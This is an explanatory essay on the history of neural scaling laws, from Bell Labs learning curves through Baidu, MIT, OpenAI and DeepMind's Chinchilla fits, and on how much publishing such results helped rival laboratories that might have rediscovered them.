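# Independent Rediscovery of Neural Scaling Laws and What It Says About the Effect of Publishing Them

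## What a scaling law is and what a paper about one can teach a rival

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how much error will remain after training, given the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Researchers get one by training many small networks and fitting a curve to their errors, which they then use to estimate the error of a much bigger network. This estimate is worth money because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

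Between 2017 and 2022 four organizations published evidence for scaling laws, some of them within months of each other. If a competitor was about to find the same regularity on its own, it learned almost nothing from the paper, and a laboratory that withheld its results to avoid helping competitors would have gained almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make a related point about misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where they list independent discovery outside the scientific community among the factors that determine whether published AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Five papers matter most for scaling.

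- December 2017: at the Chinese technology company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, report that error falls along the same kind of curve in four different fields as the training data grows.
- September 2019: at MIT and partner institutions, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, give a single formula for error as the network and its data both grow.
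- January 2020: at OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, add computation to the formulas and say how best to spend it.
- May 2020: also at OpenAI, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, present GPT-3, a language model more than ten times the size of any earlier one of its type.
- March 2022: at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, present Chinchilla, a smaller model that beats larger ones because it trained on far more text.

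### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. It cannot reach zero on real language, because a writer's next word is always partly unpredictable. Scaling laws for images or speech often use the number of mistakes instead of this average.

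A model's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. The amount of data, D, is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, because for each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

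In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. It has the form y = ax⁻ᵏ, where the exponent k determines how steeply y falls, and its graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 used a power law to quantify the trend.

For a language model with the best size for its compute budget, and with plenty of data, the 2020 OpenAI formula is

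$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a fitted constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that runs for a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A run of 10 petaflop-days should reach a loss of about 2.37 and a run of 100 should reach about 2.11. In terms of probability, the model's typical bet on the correct next token goes from roughly 9 percent to roughly 12 percent. The exponent shifts a little with the conditions. When Kaplan and colleagues held the batch size fixed (the number of tokens that the computer processes between one adjustment and the next), they got 0.057, which gives a factor of 0.88.

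Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by the same 11 percent, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Taken alone, the formula makes more spending look like a bad investment, because it predicts a small, precisely predictable improvement in a number that customers don't ask about. Whether a competitor learned anything worth acting on depends on more than the curve.

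### Predictability, allocation and usefulness

A reader of these papers could learn three separate things, and the case for rediscovery differs for each.

Predictability here means knowing that loss falls along a regular curve, so that small experiments can forecast the results of large ones. Hestness and colleagues presented this as a planning tool. They wrote that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a known curve lets a developer estimate the data and compute needed for a given accuracy. Any laboratory with a modest cluster can look for the curve in its own experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues forecast large-scale errors to within about 5 percent from networks with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and none of their full-size language models exceeded 41 million parameters. It is harder to know how far the curve continues, and Li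 and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law can safely be projected. The OpenAI fits rested on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, so the GPT-3 paper gave readers new evidence that the curve continued at that scale.

Allocation is the knowledge of how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer that doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. The compute-optimal allocation is the split with the lowest loss, and it lies between a huge undertrained model and a tiny overtrained one. The number of tokens per parameter shows which split a developer chose. It is about 1.7 for GPT-3 and 20 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about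 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction between scaling laws that predict performance and those that look for the best ratio.

The published advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data changed. For ten times the compute, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended growing the model about 5.5 times and the data about 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that both should grow about equally, roughly 3.2 times each. A rival that believed the earlier paper learned something it later had to unlearn, a possibility people tend to overlook when they talk about "giving away secrets".

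A loss curve does not show usefulness, meaning that a very large model becomes good enough at tasks people care about to justify its cost. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether continued improvement in loss would turn into improvement on relevant language tasks. They compared the loss curve to the growth of an economy, which doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. Brown and colleagues took the smooth loss trend as a reason to think that other abilities might grow with scale too, and they built GPT-3 to find out. They focused on few-shot learning, in which a user puts a handful of worked examples into the model's input and the model continues the pattern without further training. This ability improved steeply with size, although GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and inference.

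The independent writer Gwern, whose essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is the best-known early reading of GPT-3, thought that nobody could have predicted from even its standard benchmark scores what the model could do when people played with it. He had also expected the curve to bend before 100 billion parameters. Even a close reader of the scaling papers could therefore be surprised in May 2020, and no cheap experiment could have shown how useful the model would be. A laboratory had to pay for the large model, at a cost that Gwern put at around $5 million, or wait for somebody else to.

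A paper conveys none of the three completely. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, only 28 describe how the researchers fitted their curves and only 19 supply the analysis code. A competitor that reads such a paper learns that a result exists and roughly what it is, but has to redo much of the work. Repeating or refitting a result that one already knows of is replication, whereas independent rediscovery means reaching the result without having learned it, directly or indirectly, from those who found it first.

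### The counterfactual effect of a paper

The counterfactual effect of publishing a result on one rival is the time between the paper's date and the date the rival would otherwise have learned the result. If a laboratory's own experiments would have revealed the power law in September 2020, a paper from January 2020 saved it eight months. If the laboratory had already measured the curve in 2019, the difference is negative and the effect on its knowledge is zero, though the paper may still have reassured its managers. The effect varies by rival and by result. The same paper could save a large company no time in learning that performance is predictable, save a university group two years, and mislead both about how to allocate compute.

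Without the paper, the rival could still learn the result from its own work, from someone it hired, or from the next group to publish. But the next group may have depended on the missing paper. Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT call the Baidu study the prior work most relevant to their own. Without it, their paper might have come later or been weaker. In that case, using September 2019 as the fallback date, when the rival would have learned the result anyway, would understate the Baidu paper's effect. The fallback date depends on the rediscovery rate, which is the expected number of independent rediscoveries per year. Counting dependent papers makes that rate look higher than it was.

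A competitor also needs more than knowledge to act, so publishing a scaling law can affect what it knows and what it does very differently. To measure the effect on action, the relevant date is when the competitor starts training a large model or releases one. Developers did build bigger models without any published law for compute. Brown and colleagues trace how language models published before 2020 grew from 100 million parameters to 11 billion. A company may also know the law and own the machines but still not train a large model.

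The launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest case. Six months earlier, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern had predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let users work with their models directly. In a later note he calls this his most important wrong prediction and attributes the error to the launch, a "Sputnik moment" that panicked those companies. They had known the scaling results for years by then, and they changed their behavior because of a popular product, not a new formula.

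Hoffmann and colleagues, at a rival laboratory, also report a direct effect on what developers did. They say that after the OpenAI paper of January 2020 the field trained larger and larger models "as a result", and that many developers followed that paper and GPT-3 in training on about 300 billion tokens. They say this in their introduction and do not measure causation. Still, it is hard to attribute such a specific shared choice to coincidence.

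### Redundancy and persuasion

One position holds that repeated discovery made each of these papers nearly redundant. Three groups published scaling results between December 2017 and January 2020, and Kaplan and colleagues note that the MIT paper appeared after they had finished their own work. Hestness and colleagues cite earlier work by theorists who derived power-law learning curves in the early 1990s, and a 2001 study by Banko and Brill of a word-choice task whose errors appear to follow such a curve. Meanwhile, hardware was getting cheaper and every company could see that bigger models did better. On this view, if OpenAI had published nothing, others would have reached the same results by small steps, perhaps a year or two later. People who hold this view can grant that a year or two matters a good deal to whoever wants to be first, and still claim that no single paper moved the date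 by much.

One argument against the redundancy view is that the discoveries were linked. Kaplan and colleagues, like the MIT group, knew the Baidu study, and they describe it as among the closest to their own. If each group started from what the last one had shown, the three papers are closer to one discovery made in stages, and counting them as three separate discoveries exaggerates how inevitable the result was. The footnote about timing only partly supports the redundancy view, because it bears on whether OpenAI needed the MIT paper but not on how much it relied on Baidu's.

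In the other version, anyone could have found the formula, but belief in scaling was scarce. Gwern wrote in 2020 that Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked "a vision". He quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas were already there and that, once data and compute were in place, the missing piece was conviction. This would explain why a published law could go unused for years, and why GPT-3 might have moved competitors when the formulas had not. Gwern was judging the laboratories from outside, partly from what researchers posted on Twitter, so his account of what they believed is an inference. On that basis he thought it unlikely in 2020 that many organizations would change their research philosophy, but by his own account two years later, several had built their own GPT-3s and both Google laboratories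 were putting scaling first. A defender of the persuasion view will answer that these organizations had been persuaded.

Hindsight makes it hard to settle the matter by asking the people involved. According to Gwern, researchers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper as wasteful, and half a year later many of them said they had seen it coming and that it was only an extrapolation. Someone who now recalls that scaling was obvious in 2019 may be right, but dated documents from the time are better evidence.

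Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whom Gwern also quotes, made an earlier version of the persuasion argument. He wrote of the atomic bomb that the largest single item of information anyone could make public was that such weapons exist, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. He expected "quasi-independent realization" anywhere in the world within a few years. This agrees with the redundancy view that the delay is short, and it explains the short delay as the persuasion view does, by the knowledge that the thing can be done. If he is right about scaling too, a laboratory that withheld its formulas but let the world see GPT-3 at work would have kept back the less valuable information.

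## The Baidu, MIT and OpenAI experiments of 2017 to 2020

Researchers were extrapolating learning curves, which plot a model's error against its amount of training data, almost 25 years before Baidu's paper. The experiments of 2017 to 2020 applied this method to much larger networks and more varied data. The groups also studied how to divide effort between a bigger network and more data, and gave conflicting answers.

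### Learning curves before 2017

In the early 1990s a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and more designs for digit-reading networks than it could afford to train. One full training run could take three weeks. Trying every design on a small sample first was risky, because learning curves can cross. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, illustrate a case in which the design that does best on 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for anyone who has more than 15,000. They therefore fitted a curve to each design and compared the curves at the full size of the data. They assumed that the error on new examples falls toward a floor:

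$$E(l) = a + \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}}$$

Here l is the number of training examples, a is the floor, and b and α determine how high the curve starts and how steeply it drops. They also assumed that the training error rises toward the same floor at the same rate. The two errors then add up to 2a and differ by 2b/l^α, so the sum and the difference are both straight lines on logarithmic axes, and a few small training runs are enough to find all three constants.

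Cortes and colleagues used the method to decide whether an enlarged version of the LeNet network was worth the three weeks that full training would take. From three runs of the new network, the largest on 12,000 digits, they predicted that its error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old network's. They did the full run, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. Laboratories use scaling laws the same way today, on a much larger scale. The method was in print by 1993, so anybody could have copied it.

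Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, complained that researchers still compared their methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were available online. They chose a task that needed no hand labeling, picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", because any correctly written sentence already contains the answer. They trained models on subsets of a billion-word collection. Baidu's researchers later estimated that two of Banko and Brill's models had grown in size as the 0.72 power of the amount of training data.

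The shape of the curve was still unsettled in 2017. That year Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing amounts of data and concluded that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, which leads to different forecasts than a power law. Hestness and colleagues call this conclusion curious and say the field had yet to establish whether power laws hold across most uses of deep learning.

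### Baidu's search for the best model at every data size

Baidu's researchers ran experiments in four fields: machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, they trained recent leading model designs on subsets of a large data set. Each subset was about twice as big as the last, and the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model in a field on the same held-out examples.

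A network of fixed size stops improving once it has more data than it can use. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A learning curve for a single network therefore mixes the effect of more data with the limits of the network's size. To separate them, Hestness and colleagues searched for the best network at each data size. They tried a grid of designs on the smallest subset and kept the best one. They used its size to guess how large a network the next subset would need, trained a batch of candidates near that size, and kept the one with the lowest error. They then drew the learning curve through the results of the best networks.

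The winners' errors followed a power law in every field, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. The third column below shows how much extra data would halve the error for each exponent, if the power law held that far.

| Field | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent for growth of best model size with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, word by word | 0.066 | about 36,000 times | 0.69 to 0.78 |
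| Language, letter by letter | 0.094 | about 1,600 times | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Translation | 0.128 | about 225 times | not given |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | about 10 times | not given |
| Image classification (share of wrong answers) | 0.31 | about 9 times | 0.57 |
| Image classification (loss) | 0.35 | about 7 times | 0.57 |

Hestness and colleagues expected an exponent of 0.5 or 1 from theory. In an appendix, they prove that a program that estimates a coin's odds by counting flips gets 0.5, so four times as many flips halve its error. The error of real networks fell far more slowly as data was added, and that of language models fell slowest of all. They could not explain the exponents and concluded that developers have to measure them in each field.

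Changing the design of the network moved the curve up or down without changing its steepness. Language models with two layers, models with four layers and a quite different type of recurrent network (one that reads text a word at a time and keeps a running memory) all had nearly the same exponent, although the four-layer models did about 1.5 percent worse. Lines with the same slope never cross, so if this result is right, the Bell Labs precaution is unnecessary within a field as long as every design is already on its power law, and a developer can trust a ranking of designs made on small data.

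The last column of the table shows that the best model size always grew more slowly than the data. When the word-level data doubled, the best network grew by a factor of about 1.6, so the amount of text per parameter increased.

On the largest language subsets, the errors drifted above the trend. The researchers took the drift as a sign of bad tuning, tried more batch sizes and learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and closed much of the gap. The tuned models ended up on the line or just above it. This is sensible engineering, and extra tuning can't produce a low error that the network is unable to reach. But the researchers chose which models to retune partly by whether they missed the line, which is a reason for a little caution about how neatly the results fit it.

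Hestness and colleagues estimated that their data took roughly 50 years of time on a GPU, the type of chip on which developers train networks. That is about 438,000 hours, which would have cost about $2 million at a rental price of $4.50 an hour. The longest run took six weeks, and the largest models often ran out of memory. A rival company could afford this, but most university groups could not. Much of the expense presumably came from the search and from covering four fields, though. Someone who only wanted to test whether a language model's loss follows a power law could do so for much less.

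### Komatsuzaki's study on a single GPU

In *One Epoch Is All You Need* (June 2019), Aran Komatsuzaki, of the School of Mathematics at Georgia Tech, proposed gathering enough text that the model never sees a passage twice. Developers were making anywhere from ten to a couple of hundred passes, or epochs, over the same text, although new text from the internet was nearly free.

He trained three transformers (the network design that the GPT models use) with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters, each for 65,000 steps, on subsets of the same billion-word collection that Baidu had used. The middle one, trained only on fresh text, took 20,000 steps to match the best loss that a copy reached in 65,000 steps of training on a tenth of the text ten times over. For part of each run, the loss fell as a power law in the number of steps, with an exponent of about 0.067, which he notes is close to Baidu's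 word-level figure. The match means less than it appears to, because Baidu's exponent describes the best network at each data size, while his describes a network of fixed size as training goes on. He also knew Baidu's result, so this was at most a replication, but it shows that one person with one GPU could see the regularity.

Komatsuzaki also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, a question he says the Baidu group had not addressed. Its researchers let compute grow along with the data, so they never faced this trade-off. He held the product of parameters and tokens constant and looked for the split that gave the lowest loss. After adjusting his three learning curves for the compute used per step, he found that the ranges in which each model size was best overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter. He took the geometric mean of the two ends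 and rounded it to 5. At that ratio, the best model size grows in proportion to the length of training, and a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the data about 3.2 times larger.

DeepMind's 2022 correction reached the same proportions, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Crediting Komatsuzaki with finding the answer first would be generous. He compared three model sizes that differ by a factor of seven, the range for his largest model had no upper limit, and he assumed a constant ratio instead of measuring how the best ratio changes with scale. He called the rule a heuristic and hoped that others would check it on larger models. By his count, GPT-2, OpenAI's early 2019 language model, had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter including repeats, and he guessed that his two changes might cut the cost of training such a model by a factor of ten.

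### MIT's joint formula for size and data

The Baidu search took a lot of compute because it started over at every scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this by choosing a network and its settings in advance and changing only the width of its layers to make it smaller. They repeatedly cut the training data in half and the parameters to a quarter, then trained the network at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each of nine data sets. Six of these consisted of images, including ImageNet, with 1.2 million pictures, and much smaller collections of textures and aircraft. The other three consisted of text, the largest being 100 million words of Wikipedia.

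When they held one quantity fixed and increased the other, the error fell along a power law and then leveled off. A single formula covers both cases:

$$E(n, m) = \frac{a}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{m^{\beta}} + c$$

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term almost vanishes with a huge amount of data, and the second with a huge network. The constant c is the error that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. To cover networks so small or so short of data that they do no better than random guessing, Rosenfeld and colleagues wrapped the formula in a second function, which they say they chose for convenience. The combined formula has at most six adjustable constants for more than 40 measurements. When they fitted it to nine tenths of the measurements and predicted the rest, it was off by less than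 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation below 5 percent.

The harder test was forecasting from runs with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.5 percent on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and by 0.5 percent on the large Wikipedia set, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The method failed where the small runs were still close to random guessing, as with the aircraft and texture collections, because results from a network that has barely started to learn can't be used to predict how fast it will improve. A rival that looked for a scaling law using runs that were too small would have hit the same problem and might well have concluded that no law existed.

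Their formula also contains an answer on allocation, though they didn't do much with it. If every run makes the same number of passes over the data, compute is proportional to m times n. They looked for the smallest product that still gives a chosen error, and with the scale set so that a equals 1 the solution is

$$\frac{\alpha}{n^{\alpha}} = \frac{b\beta}{m^{\beta}}$$

The left side is how much the error falls when a developer increases the data by a given small percentage, and the right side is the equivalent for model size. Since one percent more of either takes the same compute, a run reaches a given error with the least compute when the two gains are equal. If they were unequal, the developer could lower the error by moving some compute to the quantity with the larger gain.

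When model size m and data size n are kept in balance, m grows as n to the power α/β. The group's fitted values for the large Wikipedia set are α = 0.74 and β = 0.56, so the model should grow somewhat faster than the data. Ten times the compute would allow a model about 3.7 times as large and about 2.7 times as much text. Rosenfeld and colleagues never state or test this consequence. It would not have been safe to rely on it for large language models, because their networks were small and they kept the training settings fixed as the scale changed, which they list as a limitation.

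### OpenAI's three exponents and its advice on size

Kaplan and colleagues studied only language, and mostly transformers, but over a much wider range of sizes. Their models had from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets had from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts.

Besides the compute law they found one for parameters and one for data, and each of the three holds when the other two quantities are plentiful:

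$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6 percent. They tried other curves, including logarithms, and the power law fit clearly better.

As at Baidu, the details of the design mattered little at OpenAI. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model of about the same size. The lines were clean only when OpenAI left the embeddings (the tables of numbers that represent each token and its position) out of the parameter count. With the embeddings included, models of different depths fell on different curves. A rival that made the same plot with the total number of parameters would still have seen a trend, but a messier one.

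The advice on allocation came from a fourth formula, for the loss of a model of size N after S training steps (adjustments of the parameters):

$$L(N, S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

The first term is the loss that a model of this size would reach if training went on forever. The second is the extra loss from stopping early, and its exponent is about ten times as large as the first term's. The formula counts steps as if every batch were very large, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. A bigger model needs more compute per step, so a fixed compute budget allows fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues solved for the size with the lowest loss and found that a developer should stop when the loss is still about 10 percent above its final level. They thought researchers typically trained to within about 2 percent of it. By their formula, stopping at 10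 percent with a model 2.7 times larger reaches the same loss as stopping at 2 percent, with 65 percent less compute.

According to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. The number of training steps hardly changes, because the additional tokens go into larger batches. The paper's fitted constants give a model of about 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens for a budget of one petaflop-day, or 15 tokens per parameter. For 1,000 petaflop-days, they give about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, or 0.6 tokens per parameter. The paper concludes that "big models may be more important than big data."

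By the paper's own figures, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Under the paper's compute law, 20 percent more compute lowers a loss of 2.4 by about 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the losses of two runs that differ only in their random starting point also vary by about 0.02. A developer can therefore miss the best size by a factor of two without seeing a difference larger than ordinary noise. This makes it easier to choose a size for one model, but harder to measure how the best size changes with scale.

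They also listed some caveats, one of which directly affects their advice. The best learning rate depends on the length of the run, and short runs may tolerate a higher one. They recommended stopping runs well before the loss settles, but they had not tried higher learning rates on such runs.

They also noticed a conflict among their own formulas. If data grows as slowly as they advised, then at some scale the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, within a factor of ten either way, and wrote that this point was still many orders of magnitude away. They said the laws might break down at or before it, and conjectured that a model at that scale would have extracted all the reliable information in the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented four months later, took about 3,600 petaflop-days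 to train, more than a third of their estimate.

### Where the results agree and where they conflict

All three groups found that error falls predictably with scale, though their methods differed. Baidu's researchers searched for the best network at every scale, the MIT group kept its settings fixed, and OpenAI's researchers trained models spanning six orders of magnitude in size. Each time, the error fell smoothly over almost the whole range in which networks learned anything. The groups disagree about the exact shape of the curve. For ImageNet, the MIT group's data exponent is 0.75 and Baidu's is 0.31. Part of the gap probably comes from the constant c in the MIT formula, because subtracting a floor from a curve makes the remainder fall more steeply. Similarly, in Baidu's own translation experiments, the fits for a single network with a floor had exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, while the curve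 through the best networks had an exponent of 0.128.

The floor matters a good deal to a forecaster because a formula that levels off and one that doesn't can agree over the measured range and still diverge at a thousand times that scale. OpenAI's researchers saw no sign of leveling off in 2020, although they knew it had to happen eventually. They later included a floor when they forecast the loss of GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute, made the prediction shortly after the run started, and found it highly accurate. This is the Bell Labs formula of 1993 with compute in place of training examples.

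A competitor could not simply copy the published numbers. Kaplan and colleagues note that their constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning, and Baidu's exponents vary by field.

Baidu's and OpenAI's results on allocation look very different. If a developer makes its language model eight times larger, Baidu's word-level results imply that it should collect about 20 times as much text. Under OpenAI's rule for avoiding overfitting (memorizing the training text at the expense of performance on new text), it needs about 5 times as much, and under OpenAI's rule for the best use of compute, only about twice as much. The number of tokens per parameter therefore rises with scale in Baidu's results and falls in OpenAI's. Kaplan and colleagues mention the conflict in their account of earlier work but do not try to explain it.

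Some of the disagreement arose because the groups asked different questions. Baidu's researchers asked which network does best on a given set of data, regardless of compute, while OpenAI's asked which does best on a given compute budget with unlimited data. A bigger network that makes one quick pass over its text can be a good answer to the second question but a poor one to the first. The groups also used different kinds of network, and Baidu trained its language models without dropout, a guard against overfitting that OpenAI used. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed, because nobody ran both set-ups side by side at the time. Even on the second question, Komatsuzaki's heuristic kept the ratio of data to parameters constant while OpenAI's formula let it fall steeply as models grew, and the MIT exponents for Wikipedia lie in between.

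This is the difference between the two kinds of result that matters most for rediscovery. A laboratory that ran its own experiments in 2019 would very likely have found a power law, because everyone who looked carefully did. It is much less certain that it would have reached OpenAI's advice on allocation. It could have reached any of the four answers, depending on how it stopped its runs and which questions it asked, and it would have had little reason to doubt its result.

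None of the three groups showed that a much larger model would be useful. Baidu came closest in one sense, because it measured the share of wrong characters in speech recognition and of wrong words in translation, which users would notice. But its researchers relied on a common belief that better accuracy leads to better products, and their networks were ordinary ones for their tasks. The MIT group used standard test sets. OpenAI's researchers measured the loss on several kinds of text that the model had not trained on, including books and Wikipedia, and found that it fell along with the main curve. This shows that the improvement wasn't peculiar to one collection of text, but they had still measured only loss. Komatsuzaki went further than any of them, but only by speculating that a model like GPT-2, trained on enough varied text, might perform tasks without task-specific training afterward.

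| Study | Predictability | Allocation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | Forecast the error at 60,000 digits from runs on up to 12,000 | Not studied | Not studied beyond digit reading |
| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Errors on one word-choice task appear to follow a power law in the data | Model size grows more slowly than data, by Baidu's later estimate | Not studied beyond the one task |
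| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Power laws in data in four fields, exponents about 0.07 to 0.35 | Best model grows more slowly than data (exponents 0.57 to 0.92); compute not held fixed | Assumed that lower error means better products |
| Komatsuzaki, June 2019 | Power law in training steps, exponent about 0.067 | About 5 tokens per parameter at any scale, from three model sizes | Speculated about tasks without further training |
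| Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | One formula for size and data on nine data sets; average extrapolation error under 5 percent | General rule for the cheapest split, not tested | Not studied |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Power laws in size (0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050) | Most extra compute into size: parameters as C^0.73, tokens as C^0.27 | Left open |

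## DeepMind's Chinchilla fits of 2022 and the later refits

For 26 months, no one published strong evidence against OpenAI's 2020 advice to spend most extra compute on a bigger model. Then Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the best split between model size and data in three ways and found each time that the two should grow at about the same rate.

### Three estimates of the best split

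The DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 transformers, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warmup and then let it decay until the run ends. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the decay to the length of every run because the final loss was clearly worse when they planned it for a run more than 25 percent longer than the real one.

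In the training-curve method, DeepMind trained each of a set of model sizes for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and recorded how the loss fell as each run used compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the lowest loss across all the runs and noted the model size and number of tokens that had produced it. Both the best size and the best number of tokens grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

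In the fixed-budget method, DeepMind trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and gave each model only as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models can't make use of all their data and the largest get too little. DeepMind fitted a parabola to loss against size for each budget, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law to the nine results. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the matching amount of data as compute to the power 0.51.

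The formula method fits a single equation, of the same shape as the MIT group's, to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The best split of compute between model size and data comes from replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the N that gives the lowest loss. That N grows as C to the power β/(α + β), which is one half if α and β are equal. DeepMind's unrounded constants give exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data.

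The three methods give similar exponents but different recommended amounts of data. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues list 3.7 trillion tokens under the training-curve method, 4.3 trillion under the fixed-budget method and 12 trillion under the formula method. They attributed the difference to a bend in their measurements at large scale, where the formula method gives the data more weight.

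### Chinchilla against Gopher

In a small test with 10²¹ operations, OpenAI's formula recommended a model with 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's training-curve method recommended one with 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model very close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

The large test used the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. The three methods estimated the best size for that budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose the top of the range, 70 billion, and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

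On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that mark 15 months early.

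Besides being smaller than Gopher and training on more data, Chinchilla used an improved training algorithm, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a slightly different mix of text. DeepMind had no other comparable runs at this scale, including at sizes between the two. The comparison is good evidence that Gopher was far too big for its compute budget, but it can't show whether the best ratio was 10, 20 or 40 tokens per parameter.

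### Why OpenAI's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement. OpenAI had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and had used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. At that point most of the learning-rate decay is still to come, so the loss is higher than in a run planned for the shorter length. They also thought that OpenAI's models were too small to show the trend at large scale. They demonstrated that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and training data.

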